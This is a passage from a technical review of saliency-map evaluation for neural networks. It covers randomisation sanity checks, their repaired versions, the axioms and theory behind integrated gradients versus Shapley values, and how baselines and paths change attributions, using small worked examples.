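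Binder and colleagues then compared the randomisation test with a measure of faithfulness. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches with blurred copies, one at a time, and recorded how fast the predicted probability fell. In all three networks they tried, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomisation test had ranked guided backpropagation below these three methods.

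That result supports guided backpropagation less strongly than it appears to, because blurring removes edges and fine texture. Guided backpropagation highlights edges, so it could do well without identifying what matters for the class. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is also imperfect. They recommend using the randomisation test only to decide whether a map responds to the model at all, not to compare methods that both pass.

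Researchers still read too much into the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a paper on image classifiers designed to be easier to interpret, applied the original version of the test, which ignores the signs of the attributions. It takes the low similarity between maps before and after randomisation as evidence that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses, but maps of random noise would also have had low similarity.

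### Two repaired tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these faults. Their Smooth version of the test averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing maps. It also randomises the layers nearest the image first, so no learned lower layers remain to preserve the picture.

With this change, the maps from gradients and SmoothGrad looked much less sensitive to the model, while the result for guided backpropagation hardly changed. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains some of the original difference between methods, but apparently not most of it.

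Their Efficient version does not compare two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes their entropy, which is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they spread evenly. The result is

(entropy for the random network − entropy for the trained network) / entropy for the trained network

If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the result is 0.25. A good method should give a positive number, assuming that a network that has learned nothing should produce a less orderly map. A method that returns pure noise should get about zero, because its maps have the same entropy for both networks.

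On this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 ranking. No method was best on every task. Random attributions usually ranked low, but in some settings they beat Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a form of LRP by a small margin, which counts against this version as a test of faithfulness. Entropy also depends only on how the scores are distributed, so moving every high score to the wrong pixels would leave it unchanged.

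Hedström and colleagues checked the tests by making small and then disruptive changes to the images or weights. A reliable test should give similar results after small changes and different results after disruptive ones. In each of the 16 combinations of task and methods, one of the new versions had the highest reliability score. But the best score was only 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many of the differences in score were no larger than the variation between runs.

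### What survives of the 2018 results

None of these critics disputes that a map must respond to the model. Every method Hedström and colleagues tested, including guided backpropagation, responded to some extent, so the claim that some popular methods are independent of the model no longer holds. The claim that integrated gradients failed also does not hold if the user keeps the signs of the attributions.

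The narrower complaint about guided backpropagation has held up. Its maps reflect what the lower layers respond to and barely depend on which class the user asked about. Sarpong and Commey (2026) still use it as their example of a method that fails sanity checks. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) offers a more favorable interpretation, that such maps show which input information a network uses rather than giving each pixel a score. Under either interpretation, the maps can't explain why a network chose "cat" over "dog".

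That may not matter for some tasks. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where small local features can indicate the disease and an image contains no competing object.

### Adding a constant to every input

A map should also stay the same when nothing relevant has changed. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) tested this with two networks. They trained the first on MNIST images with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The second had the same weights but took the images with 1 subtracted from every pixel. They adjusted the constants in its first layer to cancel the subtraction, so both networks gave the same output for every image.

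For example, a model with two input pixels might compute 2a + b. If pixel a is 0.8 and pixel b is 0 (black), the output is 1.6. After the shift, the pixels are −0.2 and −1 and the model becomes 2a + b + 3, so the output is still 1.6.

| Method | Scores for a and b before the shift | Scores after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1.6 and 0 | −0.4 and −1 |
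| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 1.6 and 0 | −0.4 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | 1.6 and 0 | 1.6 and 0 |

Kindermans and colleagues found the same pattern in the MNIST networks. The maps from the gradient and guided backpropagation did not change, while those from gradient times input and from integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros did. Integrated gradients with a black baseline produced the same maps as before because the value for black shifted along with the pixels. Whether SmoothGrad's maps changed depended on the method whose maps it averaged.

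They then shifted the pixels by different amounts, in a checkerboard pattern. The pattern appeared in the integrated gradients map for both baselines. Shifts that vary by pixel also occur in practice, because some networks subtract the average training image from their inputs.

Kindermans and colleagues count these changes as failures of reliability. But after the shift from 0–1 to −1–0, a value of zero means white, so the third row of the table compares the image with a black one before the shift and a white one after it. Both sets of scores are correct for their own comparison. If the user applies the same shift to the baseline as to the image, integrated gradients gives identical scores for any constant shift, including checkerboards, because each point on the new path has the same gradient as the matching point on the old one. The failure comes from leaving the baseline at zero after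 the meaning of zero has changed, which is an easy mistake to make when software uses zero by default.

Adding the same input-dependent quantity to all the logits can change the gradient map for a logit, even though the probabilities stay the same. People can also deliberately alter saliency maps without changing a model's predictions.

### Stable maps and unstable models

Stability measures apply the same idea to small changes in the image. A typical one changes an image slightly and divides the change in the map by the change in the image:

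instability = size of (M(x′) − M(x)) / size of (x′ − x)

Here M is the map, x is the original image and x′ is the altered one. Testers usually take the average or the largest value over many small changes. A map can easily have low instability without explaining anything. One that gives every pixel the same score has an instability of zero, and an edge detector also has low instability. Stability measures can therefore give good scores to the methods that the randomisation tests were designed to detect, just as the original randomisation test gives good scores to noise.

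Some instability comes from the attribution method itself. Sarpong and Commey trace it to random sampling in methods such as RISE, which hides random parts of an image and averages the outputs. Two runs on the same image and model then give different maps. These differences are errors in the maps, and using four times as many samples halves the typical error. A user can run the method twice to see whether the differences are small enough to ignore.

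Other instability comes from the model, and a faithful map should show it. In the plant example, the gradient for water is 1 at 0.99 litres and 0 at 1.01 litres. The score changes by 1 over 0.02 litres, so its instability is 50. With integrated gradients and a baseline of no water, the score rises only from 0.99 to 1, so its instability is 0.5. The gradient is a hundred times less stable, but at both points it correctly gives the effect of adding one more drop of water.

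Kindermans and colleagues' requirement that a saliency method "mirror the sensitivity of the model" allows for this, but a tester still has to decide which sensitivity to compare the map with. The plant's predicted growth rises by only 0.01 cm between 0.99 and 1.01 litres, so a tester who compares the map with the model's output will call the gradient unstable. Comparing the map with the model's slope instead would give a perfect match for any model, because the gradient is the slope.

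The gradient swings that Smilkov and colleagues saw between identical-looking photographs raise the same problem. The swings are real properties of the network. Someone studying how tiny changes to an image can make the network misclassify it needs to see them, but someone who wants to know why the network recognised a gazelle probably doesn't. SmoothGrad would give the second person a steadier map, but the map would describe the averaged model instead of the original.

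## What does integrated gradients measure?

Integrated gradients gave the plant's water a score of 1 where the plain gradient gave 0, because it averages the gradients at all the points between a baseline and the input. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of feature i as

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

Here F is the model's output, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, and all the features change together. The integral is the feature's average gradient along that line, and the factor in front of it is the feature's total change from baseline to input.

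In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum:

1. Divide the line from the baseline to the input into m equal steps.
2. Compute the gradient once in each step, for example at its midpoint.
3. Average the m gradients for each feature.
4. Multiply each average by the feature's change from the baseline.

For the plant's water, the function is min(x, 1), the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. With four steps, the midpoints are 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 litres. The slopes there are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 litres gives an attribution of 1 cm, the full effect of the water.

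Sundararajan and colleagues instead take the gradient at the end of each step, here at 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 litres. The function has a corner at 1 litre, so it has no slope there, and the software has to assign one. If it assigns 0, the attribution is 0.5, half the right answer. Using more steps reduces this error.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" reports that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate integrated gradients to within 5% of the exact value. The paper used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly non-linear translation network. Each step requires one gradient computation, whereas a plain gradient map requires only one.

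The exact attributions add up to the change in output, so users can check whether they have taken enough steps by comparing the sum of their estimates with that change. If the gap is too large, they add more steps. Suppose the plant received three litres of water. The exact attribution is still 1, but four midpoints give 0.75, twenty give 1.05 and a hundred give 0.99. But the check covers only the total, so errors in different features can cancel. For the model min(x1, 1) − min(x2, 1), with both features at 3 and a baseline of zeros, four midpoints give 0.75 and −0.75. These sum to the correct total of zero, although the exact attributions are 1 and −1.

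### Why the attributions sum to the change in output

The proof of completeness follows the output along the line. Let

g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′))

so that g(0) is the output at the baseline and g(1) is the output at the input. By the chain rule, the slope of g is

g′(α) = Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right.

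This argument works only if integrating F's slope along the line recovers the change in F. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed only that F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that this is not enough. Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1 but is flat almost everywhere, so integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1. Their corrected theorem requires that the output never change faster than some fixed rate, which is true of common networks, and that the gradient exist at almost every point on the line.

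The condition on the line can fail. The function max(x1, x2) is not differentiable where the two features are equal, and they are equal at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Integrated gradients is therefore undefined for that line (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*). Software still returns numbers, but they depend on how it breaks ties.

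Completeness lets users add up the scores of a group of features. In one test by Sundararajan and colleagues, a network predicted whether a molecule would be active against a biological target. Pairs of bonded atoms together contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs contributed −3%. But completeness alone is a weak requirement, because a method that assigned the whole change in output to the first feature would also satisfy it.

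### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues looked for further requirements, or axioms, because they could not tell from experimental tests whether an odd result came from the altered data, the model or the attribution method.

| Axiom | Requirement | Why integrated gradients satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score | Unchanged features score zero, so by completeness the changed one gets the whole difference |
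| Implementation invariance | Networks that give the same output for every input get the same attributions | Their gradients are the same |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions | The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients |
| Zero credit for unused features, or "dummy" | A feature that never affects the output scores zero | Its gradient is zero everywhere |
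| Symmetry | Two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline | Their gradients are equal all along the line |

The plain gradient fails sensitivity because of saturation. DeepLIFT satisfies sensitivity but fails implementation invariance. It replaces each unit's slope in backpropagation with the change in the unit's output between the baseline and the network's input, divided by the change in the unit's own input. Implementation invariance fails because the chain rule, which holds for slopes, does not generally hold for these ratios.

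Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with DeepLIFT on two small networks that give the same output for every input. For non-negative inputs, both networks compute x1 − 1 − x2 and replace negative results with 0. The second network also applies a ReLU to x1 − 1 before subtracting x2. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2 in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same values for the first network, but 2 and −1 for the second.

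Integrated gradients depends only on a network's outputs, but it can still expose a fault in the network's design. In another chemistry network, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in a molecule had identical attributions even though they were bonded to different atoms. They traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. As a result, atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically.

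### Other paths from the baseline to the input

The proof of completeness also works for curved paths. If we add up each feature's gradient times its small changes along any path, the resulting attributions sum to the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues call these path methods, and integrated gradients is the one that uses a straight line.

Lerma and Lucas illustrate attribution for the function x1·x2 by drawing the path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1) inside a square, with x1 on the horizontal axis and x2 on the vertical axis. The area under the path is x1's attribution, and the area above it is x2's. A straight path divides the square in half, so each feature gets 0.5. A path that raises x1 first and then x2 runs along the bottom and up the right side. No area lies under it, so x2 gets all the credit. Raising x2 first gives all the credit to x1.

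The path matters here because the effect of each feature depends on the other. If a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, like the plant model, each feature's slope depends only on that feature's value, so every path gives the same attributions.

### Integrated gradients and Shapley values

Shapley values that use a baseline to fill in missing features can also be computed from paths between the baseline and the input. Each order of adding the features gives a path that changes one feature at a time, and a feature's Shapley value is its average attribution over all such paths.

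Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on the function min(x1, x2), with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). The function can represent the number of bicycles a workshop can build from x1 frames and x2 pairs of wheels, so one frame and three pairs of wheels make one bicycle.

| Path from an empty workshop | Credit to frames | Credit to wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Add the frame, then the wheels | 0 | 1 |
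| Add the wheels, then the frame | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value (average of these two) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients (add both together, in proportion) | 1 | 0 |

Along the straight line, the workshop always has three times as many pairs of wheels as frames. Adding a small amount of frame would increase output at every point, while adding wheels never would, so frames get all the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer this answer or an even split. If the manager wants to know what has been holding production back, the answer is frames. If two suppliers provided the parts and want to divide the profit, an even split is easier to defend, since neither delivery was worth anything without the other.

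Shapley values and integrated gradients disagree because of a single axiom. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists five axioms for each method, and four are the same. The fifth is demand monotonicity for Shapley values and proportionality for integrated gradients. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) defines both axioms.

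Demand monotonicity requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers its attribution either. Suppose the workshop buys three more frames and now has four frames and three pairs of wheels. Output rises from one bicycle to three, but under integrated gradients the credit to frames falls from 1 to 0, because wheels are now the scarcer part. The Shapley value of the frames rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

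Proportionality requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Suppose a plant grows 1 cm for each litre of water, up to three litres, and receives one litre from rain and three from a hose. Integrated gradients gives 0.75 cm to the rain and 2.25 cm to the hose, the same 1 to 3 ratio as the water. Shapley values give 0.5 cm and 2.5 cm, although a litre from either source has the same effect on the plant.

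Integrated gradients and Shapley values also divide products differently. The volume of a box with a square base is its width squared times its height. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives two thirds of the volume to the width and one third to the height, while Shapley values give half to each. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a more extreme product, in which one feature has an exponent of 100 and the other an exponent of 1. They consider the even split naive and the 100 to 1 split equitable. Their view seems reasonable, since the model multiplies by the first feature a hundred times, but someone could still prefer equal shares because the product is zero if either feature is zero.

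A more practical reason to choose integrated gradients over Shapley values for images is that they take less computation. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, counting each pixel as one feature. Estimating Shapley values by adding the pixels in even one sampled order takes 10,000 runs of the network, while integrated gradients take 20 to 300 gradient computations. Shapley values also require running the network on images that combine some pixels from the input with others from the baseline, and these images may be unlike anything in the training data.

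Supporters of Shapley values often cite a theorem that no other attributions satisfy a certain set of axioms. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that the theorem does not single out one method in practice, because people apply the Shapley formula to models in many ways, with very different results. The original claim that integrated gradients is unique also has problems.

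### Is integrated gradients the only method that satisfies the axioms?

Two claims by Sundararajan and colleagues are not true as stated: that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom, and that only the straight-line path preserves symmetry.

The claim about path methods comes from economics. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, proved that additive ways of sharing a cost are sums of path methods. In that setting, the features are people's demands and the output is the cost of meeting them all. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, noticed that the theorem assumes costs never fall when someone demands more and nobody pays a negative share. But a network's output can fall as a feature rises, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative.

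Without those restrictions, strange methods satisfy the axioms. Lundstrom and colleagues take the function x1·x2, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0), and send the path on a detour:

| Part of the path | Change in output | Feature that gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) to (0, 1) | 0 | x2 |
| (0, 1) to (1, 1) | +1 | x1 |
| (1, 1) to (1, 0) | −1 | x2 |

The detour gives attributions of 1 and −1, whereas the straight line gives 0 and 0. The detour method satisfies all four axioms, as every path method does, yet it gives x2 an attribution of −1 even though x2 has the same value in the input as in the baseline. Friedman's theorem covers only direct paths, on which each feature moves towards its final value without reversing. No average of direct paths could produce that −1, because x1·x2 never falls when a feature rises. The four axioms therefore allow methods that Friedman's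 theorem rules out. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the axioms also allow methods that are not averages of paths.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, no feature may get a negative score if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards their input values. A method that also satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom must be an average of direct path methods. The proof adds a linear function to the model, steep enough that the sum never decreases, so that Friedman's theorem applies. The other axioms determine the linear function's attributions exactly, so the proof can then subtract them. The proof works for smooth functions, and Lundstrom and colleagues extend it to ReLU networks if the paths don't run along creases.

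Lerma and Lucas found the flaw in the claim about symmetry. The axiom applies only to two features with equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, so it doesn't restrict the path for any other pair. They constructed a rule that satisfies the axiom by using a straight line when the axiom applies and a curve when it doesn't. The rule is artificial, and they see no reason to use it in place of the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that Shapley values also satisfy the axiom, which they do by averaging over many paths.

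Something more is needed to single out integrated gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn collect four sets of conditions that do it:

| Methods considered | Conditions that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Methods that use a single direct path | Symmetry, and no effect from changing a feature's units |
| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, no effect from changing units, and proportionality |
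| All methods that use a baseline | Completeness, linearity, the dummy axiom, and at least as much credit per unit of change for a feature whose slope is at least as high everywhere (for ReLU networks, also non-decreasing positivity) |
| Methods for very smooth functions | Credit for a product in proportion to the exponents, and attributions that converge when polynomials approximate the function |

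Suppose that changing a feature's units, such as switching a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change any attribution. The path must then have the same shape for every input and baseline, apart from stretching and shifting, so we can rescale every feature to run from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. All features now have equal values at both ends, so symmetry requires them to change together, which makes the path a straight line.

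These theorems are sound, but they are only as convincing as their conditions. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models, and consider it "unlikely that there is a single best attribution method". Sarpong and Commey similarly argue that integrated gradients relies on assumptions, because each theorem fixes the path in advance. That goes too far, since three of the four sets of conditions never mention a path. But each set does contain a rule for dividing credit between features that interact, and a user who rejects that rule has no reason to accept the result.

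### When small changes to the input cause large changes in the scores

None of these axioms requires similar inputs to get similar attributions. Lundstrom and colleagues use the function |x1 − x2| and a baseline of zeros to show that similar inputs can get dissimilar attributions. The table adds the Shapley values for comparison.

| Input | Output | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
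| (1, 1.01) | 0.01 | −1 and 1.01 | 0 and 0.01 |
| (1, 0.99) | 0.01 | 1 and −0.99 | 0.01 and 0 |

Changing x2 from 1.01 to 0.99 while x1 stays at 1 leaves the output the same but moves the score of x1 from −1 to 1. The score jumps by 2 however close the two inputs are. Along the line from the baseline to (1, 1.01), x2 is the larger feature, so raising x1 lowers the output. Raising x1 increases the output along the line to (1, 0.99), because x1 is larger there. Shapley values don't jump, because they depend only on the model's outputs, which change gradually.

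Each set of integrated gradients scores correctly describes the slopes along its own line. But a reader who saw only the first row could easily conclude that x1 had strongly lowered the output, even though the two features almost exactly cancelled out. Large scores of opposite sign with a small total are a reason to try a slightly different input.

A ReLU does not always make the scores jump. When the plant's water rose from 0.99 to 1.01 litres, its integrated gradients score barely changed, because the line from the baseline to the input only crossed the corner at one litre. The scores jump when the line runs along a crease for some distance, so that a tiny change in the input moves that whole stretch to the other side. This can easily happen in a ReLU network that adds no constants in any of its layers, because its gradient stays the same all along a line from zero. With a baseline of zeros,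 integrated gradients then equals gradient times input, and can jump wherever the gradient does.

Lundstrom and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast attributions can change as the input moves, for models with smoother gradients. Suppose the slope for a feature is never larger than M in size, and the gradient changes by at most L per unit of input movement. If the feature's allowed range has width w, its attribution changes by at most M + wL/2 per unit. For a pixel that runs from 0 to 1, with M = 2 and L = 10, the limit is 7. A ReLU network has no finite L, because its gradient jumps at every crease. Replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve gives a finite limit, but the more closely the curve follows the ReLU's corner, the larger L becomes and the weaker the limit.

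## How does the choice of baseline change integrated gradients?

Integrated gradients divides the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline among the features, so changing the baseline can change the total being divided. The plant model, min(x1, 1) + 0.5·x2, predicts 1.5 cm of growth for a plant that received two litres of water and one dose of fertiliser. The table compares that plant with three others.

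| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Difference to explain | Water | Fertiliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), a plant that received nothing | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0), a plant with one litre and no fertiliser | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1), a plant with no water and one dose | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every row is correct. A gardener needs the first row to see what the water and fertiliser achieved together, but the second row, where the extra litre scores zero, if every plant gets a litre of water anyway.

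Some features have no obvious value that represents the absence of input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that has correctly learned from health records that very low blood sugar is dangerous. With a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients would give a patient's blood sugar of zero a score of zero, although that level would be fatal.

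### Why black pixels get no credit

With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero because it has the same value in the baseline and the image. Sturmfels and colleagues show a photograph of a killer whale in which the black parts of the animal score zero. A white baseline would do the same to the white parts, and any other constant colour would do it to pixels of that colour.

A black baseline defines black as "absent", so under that definition integrated gradients is correct to give black pixels no credit. But black can also be evidence for what an image shows, as it is for a killer whale.

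### What "absent" can mean

| Baseline | What "absent" means | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Black, or another constant colour | The pixel has that colour | No credit for pixels of that colour |
| Blurred copy of the image | The fine detail is gone | Little credit for smooth areas |
| Random noise | The pixel's colour is arbitrary | Chance matches with the image, unless the user averages many draws |
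| Training examples | The feature has the value it has in some other example | Needs many samples |
| Input with a neutral prediction | The model sees no evidence either way | Many inputs may qualify |
| Zero or padding embedding, for text | There is no word | The model has not learned to read it as a missing word |

One way to remove the blind spot is to use the image farthest from the input as the baseline, which turns every dark pixel white and every light pixel black. Sturmfels and colleagues reject this baseline because it still contains a lot of information about the input, as a photographic negative does.

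A blurred copy of the image looks more like missing information to a person. But each blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so a pixel in the middle of a clear sky hardly changes and gets little credit, while edges and texture get more.

A baseline of random noise doesn't favour any one colour, but some pixels in a single noise image will happen to match the photograph and score close to zero, which leaves speckles in the attribution map. Averaging the attributions over many noise images removes them. The noise can be uniform over the range of pixel values or follow a normal distribution. Sturmfels and colleagues centre their normal distribution on the photograph, so with a small standard deviation the baseline is a slightly noisy copy, and the method is closely related to SmoothGrad.

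Which baseline best represents absence depends on the data. For recordings of brain activity, *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) tried both a flat line at zero, which represents no signal, and noise with the mean and variance of real recordings, which represents a signal without its pattern over time. In particle physics, according to the review in *FRInGe* (2026), averaging over background events can give more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zeros. That makes sense, because a physicist wants to know what distinguishes an event from the background.

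### Expected gradients

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, uses the training data as its baselines:

1. Draw a training example to serve as the baseline.
2. Pick a random point on the straight line between that example and the input.
3. Compute the gradient there and multiply it by each feature's change from the baseline.
4. Repeat many times and average the results.

With enough samples, the attributions sum to the model's output for the input minus its average output over the training examples. They therefore explain why this prediction differs from the average one.

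Averaging attributions over many baselines can give a different result from using the average baseline. Suppose the plants in the training data received either 0 or 2 litres of water and either 0 or 1 dose of fertiliser, in all four combinations equally often. For the plant with two litres and one dose, expected gradients gives water 0.5 and fertiliser 0.25. Water gets 0.5 because it scores 1 against the dry plants and 0 against the watered ones. The average plant received one litre and half a dose. If that plant is the baseline, water scores 0, because one litre already gives the full effect. No plant in the data received one litre, and Sarpong and Commey point out that the mean of a dataset can be highly atypical of it.

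Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients before the attributions sum to the right total. Its scores are also harder to interpret, because each pixel's score combines comparisons with hundreds of unrelated photographs instead of a single baseline.

### Neutral predictions

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline at which the model's output is near zero, so that the attributions account for nearly the whole prediction. In *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) object that an input that looks neutral to people may not have an output near zero. The function x + 1, for example, equals 1 at x = 0. They also note that several inputs may have an output of exactly zero, as (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) does at 1, 2 and 3.

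The second objection doesn't affect a model with only one feature, because completeness gives that feature the same score from any of the three points, but it matters when there are two features. The model x1 + x2 − 2 outputs 2 at the input (2, 2) and zero at (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), so those last three points are all neutral baselines. The baseline (2, 0) gives attributions of (0, 2), which assign the whole output to x2. The baseline (0, 2) gives (2, 0), which assigns it all to x1, and (1, 1) gives (1, 1), which splits it equally.

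Liu and colleagues prefer a set of baselines, each a copy of a default image with randomly chosen patches of the real image pasted in. They run integrated gradients from each baseline and average the results, hoping to approximate Shapley values, but the published procedure does so only loosely. With ten patches, it would paste in either none or nine about 86% of the time, whereas the Shapley formula gives equal weight to every number from zero to nine.

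*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) narrows the choice of baseline for medical images. Air looks black on a chest X-ray, so with a black baseline the dark gap that reveals a collapsed lung would get little attribution. The paper's ideal baseline has a neutral prediction and differs from the patient's image only in the smallest set of pixels that causes the original prediction. Integrated gradients then assigns zero to every other pixel and divides the whole difference between the two predictions among the causal pixels. But producing such a baseline would require already knowing which pixels matter. In practice, the quality of the explanation is limited by the method used to generate a healthy version of the scan.

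For text, the features are embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. No word has this embedding, but they argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so zero represents a word of no importance. Another option is the embedding of the padding token, which fills short texts up to a fixed length. Many models ignore padding during training, so its embedding may be arbitrary. With either baseline, the points between it and a real word's embedding don't correspond to words, so the scores depend partly on how the network extrapolates.

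### Judging baselines by removing pixels

Sturmfels and colleagues compared candidate baselines on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4, an image classifier, had classified correctly. They removed the top-ranked pixels, either replacing them with the mean or blurring them, and recorded how fast the logit of the correct class fell. Training examples and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when they removed pixels by blurring.

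That last result is hard to interpret because the test and the baseline used the same definition of "absent". Sturmfels and colleagues ask whether a uniform noise baseline would do better in a test that replaced pixels with uniform noise. A second test blanked out a box around the centre of mass of each map. All the baselines did about equally well on it, and only slightly better than a map of random noise, possibly because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

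Choosing a baseline by looking at the maps is no safer. In one experiment, the brightness of the top-left corner of each handwritten digit image encoded which digit it was. The network was over 99% accurate, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner. A blurred edge detector outlined the digit itself, which most people would have found more convincing. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

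### Changing the path instead

Other researchers kept the black baseline and changed the path from it to the image. One reason is that, as Sarpong and Commey describe, a straight line from a baseline of zeros starts outside the range of the training data, where nothing in training constrains the gradients. In Inception V4, for example, the logit of the correct class rose near the start of the line and then flattened, so most of the attribution came from very dark versions of the photograph.

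The flat part of the path also adds noise to the attributions. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) found in *Guided Integrated Gradients* that individual gradients stay large there even though the output barely changes. The positive and negative contributions nearly cancel in the total, but they remain as speckle in the scores of individual pixels.

Their method, Guided IG, is designed to avoid large gradients. At each step, it selects the 10% of pixels with the smallest gradients, among those that have not yet reached their values in the image, and moves only these towards those values. The attributions still satisfy completeness, but the path now depends on the model. The steps for one image also have to run in sequence, because each step depends on gradients from the previous one.

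The order in which a path changes the features can affect their attributions. Suppose a plant's growth is x1·(1 + x2), so that fertiliser (x2) helps only if the plant has water (x1). From (0, 0) to (1, 1), growth rises by 2 cm. The straight-line path attributes 1.5 cm to water and 0.5 cm to fertiliser. To avoid large gradients, Guided IG changes fertiliser first, because its gradient is zero while the plant is dry. Water then gets all 2 cm and fertiliser gets nothing, which hides the interaction between them.

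Blur IG starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and gradually sharpens it, which changes both the baseline and the path. A pixel can get credit even if its first and last values are equal, because its colour can change along the path.

Spectral IG also goes from coarse to fine. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies singular value decomposition to the difference between the image and the baseline. This decomposition writes the difference as a sum of simple patterns ordered by size. The path starts with the largest patterns, which tend to be broad shapes, and adds the smallest last. A setting controls how much the periods in which the patterns are added overlap, and with full overlap the path is the ordinary straight line.

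The most elaborate paths come from generative models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic images. Running such a model backwards from a photograph gives a noise image and a curved path between the two. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a principled way to choose this path without using the classifier. It uses the flow that turns the noise distribution into the image distribution with the least total movement. Finding this flow is a problem known as optimal transport. The paper acknowledges that in the ideal case each image travels in a straight line. The method is then integrated gradients with a noise baseline matched to each photograph.

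### How much of the gain came from the baseline?

Kim and colleagues tested Spectral IG on three datasets with three networks, rating each method by its insertion score minus its deletion score, where higher is better. Spectral IG came first among ten methods in seven of the nine combinations. On ImageNet with ResNet18, it scored 0.342, against 0.159 for ordinary integrated gradients, and took only about 16% longer to run.

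Both methods had a black baseline in that comparison. An appendix repeats the test on 500 images with other baselines:

| Baseline | Integrated gradients | Guided IG | Spectral IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.156 | 0.254 | 0.345 |
| Mean colour | 0.272 | 0.332 | 0.325 |
| Blurred copy | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.314 |

Spectral IG's advantage over the straight-line path shrinks from 0.189 with a black baseline to 0.010 with a blurred one. Kim and colleagues reasonably take the small spread in the last column as a sign that their method is robust to the choice of baseline. But the table also implies that the straight-line path could achieve most of the improvement if the black baseline were replaced.

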